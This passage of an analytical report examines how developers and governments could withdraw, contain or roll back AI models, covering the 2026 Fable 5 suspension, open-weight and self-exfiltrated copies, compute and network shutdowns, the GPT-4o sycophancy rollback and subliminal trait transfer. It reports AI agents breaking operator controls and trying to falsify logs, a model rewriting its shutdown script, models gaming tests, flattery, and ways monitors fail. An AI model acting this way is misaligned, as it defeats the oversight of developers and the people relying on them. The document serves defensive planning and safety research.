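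Anthropic restored the models in stages. On June 26 the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of US organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its apps and API on July 1. It promised to restore Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry platform as quickly as possible.

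In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming than before. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

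### The effect on customers

The suspension was an annoyance for many customers. Notion switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and listed the incident as minor for almost 19 days. Netlify closed its notice after two days, although the model stayed unavailable for another two weeks. People who had tried Fable 5 since Tuesday went back to what they had used before.

Security teams had stronger reasons to object to the suspension. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defenses. She said the suspension left them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models. On June 14, more than 100 technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe,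 Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift its ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

Some of the trouble came from poor communication. Anthropic's management gave its staff several different explanations, according to NDTV. Nearly a week after the order, many employees still did not understand the reason for it, and one asked colleagues what they were telling their clients. The government's letter had not given details of its concern, so Anthropic had little to pass on. A prepared plan could only partly solve this problem, because a company can draft a message to customers in advance but cannot explain an order until it knows the reason for it.

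It is harder to tell whether the withdrawal caused problems with the substitute, Opus 4.8. IsDown's incident list shows increased errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m. on June 12, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. A rush of displaced users could have caused them, but the list also shows errors on Opus 4.8 earlier that week, before the withdrawal. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that errors affected several of the remaining Claude models on June 23. Again, there is no evidence that the suspension caused them.

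A withdrawal can also outlast the ban that caused it. The web-publishing company Cosmic had moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 automatically. When Fable 5 returned, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until somebody switched them back, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. That default is sensible if the withdrawn model was dangerous, because each customer then has to decide whether to use it again. But some customers may never return, and losing them is one reason developers are reluctant to withdraw a model.

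### How a defecting model would be harder to withdraw

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, in a single Friday evening in June. Most of the four and a half hours it took probably went into decisions and messages, since Willison's script received a normal reply and then a refusal about a minute later. With a rehearsed plan, Anthropic could perhaps have withdrawn the model in under an hour.

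Even if it had taken as long as the one in June, a shutdown ordered early in the July attack on Hugging Face could have interrupted the attack. But Anthropic's shutdown time was counted from when it received an order, and OpenAI began investigating too late for any order to help.

The decision in June also came from outside Anthropic, which disagreed with it and called it a misunderstanding but complied. For the product in the previous section, the case is good evidence that P(reach) can be high when a model is served over the internet by its developer and a few large resellers. It provides very little evidence about P(decision) when the developer itself must decide, except that Amodei had reportedly declined to make that decision.

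The models had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have rebuilt their work around Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 was already running and good enough for most purposes. Fable 5 was like Tay and Galactica in that few firms depended on it, though it had far more users. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would be more disruptive, even if the technical steps were the same.

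The return was also easier because the government was worried about misuse. Anthropic could leave the model as it was and add a classifier for one technique, which took about two weeks, and outsiders could test the result by trying the technique again. A model that acts against its developer on its own initiative may look for another route when a filter blocks the first. Testers also cannot simply repeat its attempts, because it may behave well whenever it suspects a test. Leaving Mythos Preview with trusted American security firms was likewise reasonable if the danger came from who was using it. If the danger had come from how Anthropic trained the models, Mythos Preview might have had the same fault, and restricting it to trustworthy users would have given little protection.

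Internal use is the largest gap in the evidence. Anthropic announced that it was disabling the models for customers, and the order obliged it to cut off its foreign employees, but it did not announce whether its American employees stopped too. An employer generally knows which of its staff are citizens, so the reason for cutting off every customer did not apply to them. Some internal use almost certainly continued, because the company spent the following two weeks comparing Fable 5 with other models and measuring how well the new classifier protected it, which would be hard to do without running it. Continued internal use was sensible for a misuse problem, but if a model defects, the developer should probably stop internal agents before shutting off the public apps, because the model could do more damage from inside the developer than from a customer's chat window.

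No model resisted the June withdrawal, and Anthropic had no reason to plan for one that would. It posted its notice more than an hour before Willison lost access. A defecting agent with web access could have read the notice and used the remaining time to start programs elsewhere or destroy evidence. Security teams face the same problem with human intruders, and O'Brien and colleagues noted that it is sometimes important not to let an attacker realize that anyone has noticed. They also wanted developers to contact safety-critical customers immediately, so that those customers could switch to a backup. These aims conflict when a model defects. A developer that warns a hospital first may also warn the model, especially if the hospital's messages pass through an assistant built on it. Having the hospital's backup ready beforehand resolves the conflict, because the developer can then block the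 model first and explain afterwards.

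## Copies the developer cannot switch off

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every request went through computers run by Anthropic or its partners. A developer cannot shut off a copy on outside computers this way, because requests to that copy don't pass through the developer's systems. Some developers allow such copies by publishing their models' weights for anyone to download. Thieves may also steal private weights, and a capable model might copy its own weights to outside machines (self-exfiltration).

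To stop a copy it cannot switch off, a developer needs help from outsiders such as cloud providers, AI chip makers, network operators and governments. Broader measures can reach more copies, but they also shut down more systems unrelated to the dangerous model.

### Published weights

Open-weight models, whose weights are public, have advantages. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists private use, adaptation to neglected languages, independent research and less dependence on a few large providers. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers in June would have lost nothing when the US government acted against Fable 5, but the model's developer could not have recalled the hospital's copy either. A developer can monitor the use of a model it hosts, cut off an abuser, improve the safeguards or discontinue the model, but it can do none of this with a downloaded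 copy. Whoever has the copy can remove its safety training, build it into an agent and pass the result on without the developer knowing.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrasted two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A website can make a model harder to find by taking down its files. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that determined people can still get copies stored or posted elsewhere, and that a developer cannot make users install a corrected version.

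P(reach) is the probability that a response reaches every dangerous copy. Suppose each holder of a copy has a 99% chance of deleting it on request, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is about 37% with 100 holders and about 0.004% with 1,000. For a popular open-weight model, P(reach) is therefore practically zero.

That standard is too strict for some dangers, though. An unused file on a laptop does no harm, and the AI population in Karnofsky's scenario needed hundreds of millions of running copies. If the largest hosting companies stopped running a model, most of its activity might end even though most of the files survived. This would help much more against a threat that requires many running copies than against one that a single copy could carry out.

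A downloaded model may also behave worse than the hosted version. In late November 2026, the safety organization Concordia AI reported on tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Those safeguards run on the provider's servers and do not come with the weights, so downloaded copies, which nobody can recall, run without them.

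About a week later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes most of its models, announced that it would approve the release of weights separately from the launch of an online service. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported that the company will test every model it plans to publish without server-side safeguards and compare it with other models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight model can be released after ordinary safety tests. A model at least that strong needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If it also matches the leading hosted models, the tests must show that the remaining risk is comfortably below the company's red lines.

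The lenient rule for weaker models makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already download something better gains little from them. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a model can be weaker than its rivals and still be more inclined to resist shutdown. DeepSeek distinguishes between being able to deceive and being inclined to, so its tests may catch such a model. Liu doubted whether AI companies would keep such voluntary promises once those promises conflict with commercial interests.

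Developers have to take most of the useful precautions before they release a model, because nobody can undo a release. Casper and colleagues found that filtering the training data can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of subjects such as dangerous biology, and that this protection is fairly durable. Filtering has worked less well on simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. An inclination to defect is probably more like these tendencies than like a body of knowledge, so filtering may do little to prevent it. Developers can also train a model to resist tampering, but enough further training will undo any model's safeguards.

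Staged release looks more promising for catching early defections. The developer first offers limited access, monitors the model, and publishes the weights only later, so some early defections may appear while the developer can still withdraw the model. A model that waits to defect until its weights are published would get through this stage, as it would get through any test.

Open-weight models also limit what a developer gains by withdrawing a hosted one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. A company that withdraws a model after a defection may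 therefore have only months before equally capable models are available to everyone. Those models have different weights and may not have the same fault, but they could if it comes from training methods that the whole industry uses.

### Stolen and escaped copies

Everyone knows when a developer publishes a model's weights, but a thief has good reason to hide a theft, and the developer may not discover it for months. Withdrawing the developer's own copies would not affect the thief's, and the people defending against the stolen copies would lose access to the model. A thief who wants to run a very large model at scale needs a great many AI chips, which narrows the search, but one who runs only a few copies would be much harder to find.

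*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable model that has escaped on its own has not yet spread or arranged any backup. During this window, the model still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. The operators of the machines it has reached are the people most likely to be able to act in time.

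### Cutting off computing power

A cloud company can stop a model by closing the account that is running it, shutting down the machines or, if necessary, cutting the power to a building, but it first has to know which machines to stop. Cloud companies generally do not inspect what their customers run, and a copy that somebody has renamed and trained further looks much like any other AI workload. Casper and colleagues say researchers still need to develop better ways to trace where a model came from and where people are using it.

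If the operator cannot tell the dangerous copy from the others, it must either stop a few suspected copies or stop all of them. Gruetzemacher thinks there are few options in between. An incident too large for one data center would probably involve many cooperating agents or widely scattered copies, so the response would have to expand from one site to a great many. Some of those sites would belong to companies or governments in other countries, and some copies might be on hardware that no cloud company owns. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

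AI chips are the most obvious chokepoint, because every copy of a large model needs them, no matter who holds the weights. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building chips that would work only with a valid operating license. To stop an AI system, an authority could deny authorization to the chips running it.

The license would apply to a chip whatever model it was running, so the authority would have to know which chips the dangerous copy was using or else stop innocent users too. Chips already in use without the mechanism would be unaffected, and replacing them would take years. The licensing system would also become a target, since an AI system able to forge or steal licenses could keep its own chips running and perhaps shut down other people's.

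In September 2026, Axios still described chip licensing as a proposal. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS said they needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also said that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. A licensing scheme covering only some manufacturers would push anyone who wanted to avoid it toward the others.

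### Networks and last resorts

A copy that keeps its computing power can still do less if it cannot communicate. Network operators can isolate a data center or a region, which would keep an AI system there from spreading and separate it from its other copies. Isolation would also cut off every other user in the area, and doing it worldwide would be far harder.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, asked whether any technical measure could stop an AI system that had already spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect, and found serious limits and risks in all of them:

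| Option | Intended effect | Main limits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI system from spreading and coordinating | The internet has no central switch, and a clever system might route around the damage | Severe harm to finance, public safety and other essential services |
| AI tools that hunt or crowd out the rogue system | Remove its copies, or deny them computing power | Nobody has built such tools, and they might lose the contest | People could lose control of the tools as well |
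| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons | Destroy the electronics and power supply the system needs | The effect on real, partly shielded equipment is highly uncertain | Ruined infrastructure and possible nuclear retaliation |

An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove its copies, and organize that work without the internet. Vermeer thought the systems that help people find addresses online might be easier to disrupt than the physical connections, but a capable AI might not need those systems.

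The hunting AI would be the most precise of these options. It might also have more computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centers while the rogue system would have to rely on machines it had broken into. But it would need excellent hacking skills and enough independence to defeat an adaptable opponent, while staying under human control. Vermeer suspected that no tool could do both, since the restrictions that keep it safe might also make it lose.

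The electromagnetic pulse is an especially clear example of the weakness of last resorts. A global effect would probably take hundreds of nuclear detonations in space. These would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, so a country trying to save itself from an AI system could start a nuclear war. Even without retaliation, the pulse would destroy power and communications that people needed to defend themselves, and an AI system with shielded machines or backups might recover before they did.

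Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that had spread worldwide, and that people should therefore focus on preventing such a crisis and planning a response with other countries in advance. The paper covers only this most extreme case and leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a group of data centers. Vermeer thought these would probably be better wherever people could identify the targets, which is another reason to act during the self-exfiltration window, while there are still few targets.

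### What governments have prepared

Governments can order many operators to act at once if they recognize the emergency and know whom to contact. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found that governments were poorly prepared. They had no shared understanding of which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. People could change open-weight models in ways that nobody was watching for.

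Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware scanners were necessary but might not contain an AI system, and containment could fail altogether if the system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, track large computing resources, and share information across borders. They advised developers to write escalation procedures, practice them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also advised governments to consider mandatory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, and help developers secure their model weights against theft.

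The July attack, a year later, supported part of this diagnosis. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack, but OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models were responsible. Until then, anyone who wanted to stop the attackers at their source would not have known which company to contact. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2025), an account of RAND exercises that simulated the US government's response to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, also describes finding out who was behind the attack as a central need.

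*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly supported and funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset, but the government could at least put pressure on the company. It lost that leverage when the organizers later introduced an equally capable open-weight rival with few safety restrictions.

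Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. An exercise with a few dozen people is modest evidence, and the scenario involved criminals rather than a defecting model. But a defection would probably leave less time, and the government would know even less about its opponent's intentions.

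China classifies AI incidents alongside natural disasters in its general emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Because it covers services, the guide mainly helps with models that a company still operates.

### Containment, neutralization and resilience

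Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, has developed a framework for what a response might involve once an AI system is outside anyone's control. It covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. It distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI system deliberately works against people.

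For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic cutoffs like those at stock exchanges and nuclear plants, and they should disconnect by default if someone tampers with them. People can reset them quickly once the cause is clear. Against an adversary, officials should instead escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The measures also depend on how severe the incident is:

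| Class | Accident: circuit-breakers | Adversary: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the rogue one |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency control of computing power | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinating with other countries |
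| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects |

An incident could be hard to classify in its first hours. OpenAI's July agents deliberately broke through their operator's controls, which suggests an adversary, but the attack also grew through improvised coordination among hundreds of agents, which resembles an accident. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not cover detection or explain how to tell an adversary from an accident. If officials mistake an adversary for an accident, they may reset a circuit-breaker while the AI system is waiting for them to do so.

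The framework therefore separates containment from neutralization. Containment removes an AI system's freedom to act by cutting off what it needs, such as data centers, networks or power. Neutralization ensures that the system cannot return when these are restored. After an accident, this may only require switching off whatever let the agents coordinate. Neutralizing an adversary may be harder, because it might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices or might persuade someone to help it. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. Replacing the networks and computers would make it almost certain that the system could not return, but this would be so expensive that few would do it unless the damage was already close to existential.

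How bad an incident must be to justify a given class of containment depends on the harm the containment itself would do. Gruetzemacher would set the threshold at roughly that level of harm. If the measure might fail, it should be higher:

expected harm without containment > harm done by containment / chance that it works

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that shutting down a country's networks for a week would do $100 billion of harm and had a 25% chance of stopping the AI system. The shutdown would be worthwhile only if the expected harm from the AI system exceeded $400 billion. If stored food, backup power and offline procedures cut the shutdown's harm to $20 billion, the threshold would fall to $80 billion. Officials could then act earlier and on weaker evidence, when the shutdown was also more likely to succeed.

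Gruetzemacher calls this kind of preparation resilience to containment. Another kind would prevent an AI system from ever reaching a position where people could not regain control. For instance, power plants could keep a physical shutdown that no hacker can override, and autonomous robots could stop unless they regularly received authorization from people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defenses around infrastructure would work no matter who had the weights, so they would help even against open-weight models.

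Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development because it requires no agreement to stop building anything. This seems too optimistic about the more ambitious measures. Researchers have studied for years how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but by Gruetzemacher's own account no state has acted on their findings. Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but concedes that it may not deter a system that expects people to replace it soon.

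### An international ability to halt AI work

Copies spread across borders, and a government that wants to stop one abroad must either get the other country's help or violate its sovereignty. Gruetzemacher names the lack of a plan for this as one of the framework's main limitations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has proposed international cooperation that goes beyond emergency help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue safely, while letting people keep using current, safe applications.

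Such a treaty is mainly meant to prevent more capable systems, and it would not by itself switch off a copy that had already escaped. But countries could hardly verify a halt without knowing where the large concentrations of AI chips are and having some way to stop them, and that knowledge and control would be valuable in an emergency.

Whoever controlled this power could misuse it, for example to cripple a rival's economy or to keep the best AI for themselves. The June order against Anthropic's models gives other governments a recent reason to worry. Requiring several countries to approve a halt would make misuse harder, but it would also make the halt slower and easier to block.

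States might also refuse to join a treaty, or join and cheat. Soares told The Spectator that countries should back a ban with military force and, as a last resort, bomb data centers even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons. This follows if you are as sure as Soares is that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that thinks the danger is smaller could reasonably decide that enforcing the ban this way is more dangerous than letting a state break it, and might stay out of a treaty that required such enforcement.

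A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. Governments could promise to shut down particular data centers at one another's request once the evidence met an agreed standard, without giving up the right to develop AI. Each would have a selfish reason to keep the promise, because an escaped system on its territory would threaten it too. Chatham House favors preparing draft or binding commitments before a crisis so that states can act quickly when one occurs, but adds that their use will still depend on political will at the time.

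## Rolling back to an earlier version

A halt is easier to order if something else can take over the halted model's work. The quickest replacement is usually an earlier version of the same model, because its developer knows how to run it and customers have used it before.

A rollback restores only the model's earlier weights. Using a model does not change its weights, so an old version will answer a request much as it did when it was last in service. But the developer may since have altered its filters, connected new tools, or given AI agents access to more of its systems. A rollback also does not undo anything the newer model did during its weeks or months in service.

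### What a rollback needs

To roll back, the developer needs the old weights and the program and settings used to run them. Storing these costs little. The main danger is that nobody thought to keep them, or that nobody can find the right files quickly.

Withdrawing the newer model frees the chips it was using, but servers must still load the old weights, and the old version may need more computing power for each request. Customers who cannot tolerate a gap in service need the old version running before the new one stops, which takes spare capacity. Anthropic largely avoided this problem in June 2026 because Opus 4.8 was already in service, and 9to5Mac reported that new sessions ran on it or on the user's chosen default.

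Customers' software must also still work with the old version. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on June 15. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the office automation service Make, warned customers that any workflow still using those models would then fail. Returning to an older model can also make software fail. According to a developer's blog post, *Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Retire June 15*, the replacement for Opus 4 can write four times as much text in one answer and has a different setting for how long it reasons. A program that relies on either feature might break if its requests went to Opus 4 again. The retirement date fell three days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so Anthropic was due to have fewer possible fallbacks during the suspension. A retired model can serve as a fallback only if the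 developer keeps it in working order.

An earlier version's original safety tests may no longer be a good guide to its risks, because people may have found new ways around its safeguards and it may now have tools that nobody tested it with. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company whose staff use coding agents. One danger it describes is that an upgrade changes a model's behavior overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the previous model. A rollback could likewise leave the old model running under monitoring tuned to the newer one. The developer should therefore test its fallback regularly with current tools and monitors.

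### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The best-documented rollback so far involved GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this sequence of events:

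| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| April 26 and 27 | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behavior was unacceptable |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday, April 28 | Started a full return to the previous version |
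| About 24 hours later | Finished the rollback |

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. Automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favorable results, and it released the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had even opened a chat channel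 to discuss the problem, and that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests and treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release.

Because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, it also had no good way to measure whether the version it was restoring, from late March, was any better. OpenAI said that version gave more balanced responses, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the March version may have flattered people less than the April one but still too much. OpenAI chose not to go back further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than the ones before it. Users did not get a default model that was clearly less inclined to validate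 them until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

This case was a fairly easy test of rollback for an early defection. The update was only days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and nothing resisted its removal. Even so, the rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI said it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face went from one machine to administrator-level access in about half that time. Changing the system prompt was a sensible stopgap for flattery but would be a poor one for a model that already disregards its operator's instructions. In a defection, the developer should probably block the model at once and restore the old version afterwards, even if that leaves customers without service for a day.

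### How far back to go

Successive versions often start from the same base model, produced by the long first stage of training, and differ only in the shorter training that follows. They may also share training data and reward signals. A flaw introduced before two versions diverged is likely to be in both.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless flaw that spread across several versions of its models, which began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was more noticeable in GPT-5.4, and staff saw it again when they tested GPT-5.5. They traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit had spread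 to other responses. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5 on data that contained many examples mentioning such creatures.

Going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would not have removed the goblin habit. In November, nobody could have known how far back to go, because OpenAI thought the habit might have begun before GPT-5.1. A developer that has just caught a model defecting would similarly have to choose a version to restore before it knew where the fault came from.

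Suppose, with invented numbers, that the previous version has a 60% chance of sharing the flaw and that using it instead of the withdrawn model would cost the economy $1 billion in lost ability. The version before that has a 30% chance of sharing the flaw and would cost $4 billion. Doing without any version would cost $20 billion but would carry no risk from the flaw. The expected cost of each choice is the lost ability plus the chance of a shared flaw times the harm if the flaw shows itself again:

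| Harm if the flaw recurs | Back one version | Back two versions | No version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | $4.6 billion | $20 billion |
| $10 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion | $20 billion |
| $30 billion | $19 billion | $13 billion | $20 billion |
| $100 billion | $61 billion | $34 billion | $20 billion |

Going back one version is best if the possible harm is below $10 billion, going back two is best between $10 billion and about $53 billion, and above that the developer should keep every version off. By this reasoning, OpenAI's choice in 2025 makes sense if it thought the harm from flattery was fairly small, though later reports of users in mental health crises suggest that this would have been too optimistic. An AI system acting against its developer could do much more harm, so it belongs much further down the table. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a company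 might have to withdraw earlier versions too if it was unclear whether going back would solve the problem.

The table treats the flaw as equally harmful in both old versions. An older version is usually less capable, so it might do less damage with the same flaw, which favors going further back. But it may also be easier for outsiders to manipulate, which favors the newer of the two.

Testing the earlier versions can change these odds. Suppose a test detects 80% of flawed versions and never raises a false alarm. If the previous version passes, the chance that it shares the flaw falls from 60% to about 23%. If the one before it also passes, the chance that it is flawed falls from 30% to about 8%. Going back two versions is then worthwhile only if the possible harm exceeds about $20 billion, so a good test may let the developer keep a more capable fallback. But if the flawed model tends to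 recognize tests and behave well in them, the test might detect only 20% of flawed versions. A pass would then lower the chance that the previous version is flawed only from 60% to about 55%.

A fallback with a different base model would avoid many of the shared causes. It could be another developer's model or a separate line of models that the company maintains for this purpose. Either would probably disrupt customers more than an earlier version of the model they were using, and either could still have a fault that comes from methods common to the whole industry.

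### What a rollback leaves behind

By the time a company withdraws a model, the model may have written code that is now running in products, produced data that other people are using, and given accounts or passwords to other programs. Restoring the old weights reverses none of this. Carlucci and colleagues pointed out that automated systems may already have picked up harmful output and passed it on, and that a credential issued before a change in permissions may still work afterward.

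The developer may also have trained other models on the withdrawn model's output. Developers often do this to make a smaller, cheaper model or to improve a new one, and it can pass on traits that aren't visible in the output. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which also made it misaligned in unrelated conversations. This "teacher" then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of this "student" model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the comparison models. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct and harmless-looking ones,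 the figure was about 8%, against less than 1% in the comparison models.

Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small training step toward imitating the teacher on any material never moves the student's weights against the teacher's own change, and almost always moves them partly in the same direction. In their experiments, traits passed between models with the same or closely matched base models and generally not between others. This is a problem for a developer whose new versions share a base with the withdrawn model, because those versions are also the most likely to have the withdrawn model's output in their training data.

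Removing suspicious passages from a withdrawn model's output is not enough to keep its traits out of student models trained on that output. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model told to love a certain animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases made a student up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, and the student picked up some of the preference even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. Testing students only for the behavior that got the first model withdrawn might therefore miss a related fault.

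Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small number of added weights and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. Cloud and colleagues found less consistent results on public models, where some animal preferences did not transfer. If the effect does depend on LoRA, a developer's main training runs may be safer than these experiments suggest, but a developer with a defecting model would not want to rely heavily on that.

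When Cloud and colleagues showed a model data generated by a teacher model in a prompt, without training on it, the model's preferences did not shift. An older version that resumes work on code written by the withdrawn model should therefore not pick up that model's traits just from reading the code. The code could still contain deliberate traps or hidden instructions.

### Finding and reviewing past work

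Staff have to find the withdrawn model's work before they can reverse it. Every code change should record the model version that wrote it, and every set of training data should list the models that helped produce it. Every trained model needs a record of its training data and the model it started from, so that staff can find the withdrawn model's descendants. Records of accounts and credentials should show who or what created them, so that staff can cancel any that trace back to the withdrawn model. Logs of what the agents did, and on whose instructions, help staff decide what to inspect first.

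The agents must not be able to edit these records. The July agents looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, so a log that an agent can change is weak evidence about that agent. For the same reason, staff should not rely on a model's own summary of its work.

Carlucci and colleagues described what the cleanup should achieve. If an AI system has used permissions it should not have had, the company should cancel any credentials derived from them, remove accounts and services the system created, and restore the settings it changed. If unchecked work has spread and caused losses, the company should identify everything affected, return its code and computers to a known safe state, and inspect every system that used the work. If the model influenced the tests or monitoring tools that people used to judge its safety, the company should discard the conclusions and repeat the assessments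 with independent tools.

A company with good records can restore its code to the day before the model arrived, because version control software keeps every earlier state. But people and other models will have built on the withdrawn model's work since then, so the company would lose much of their work too. That loss might be acceptable after a few days of use, but after six months it could include most of what the company produced in that time. Removing only the withdrawn model's changes keeps more work, but can introduce new faults where later work depended on those changes.

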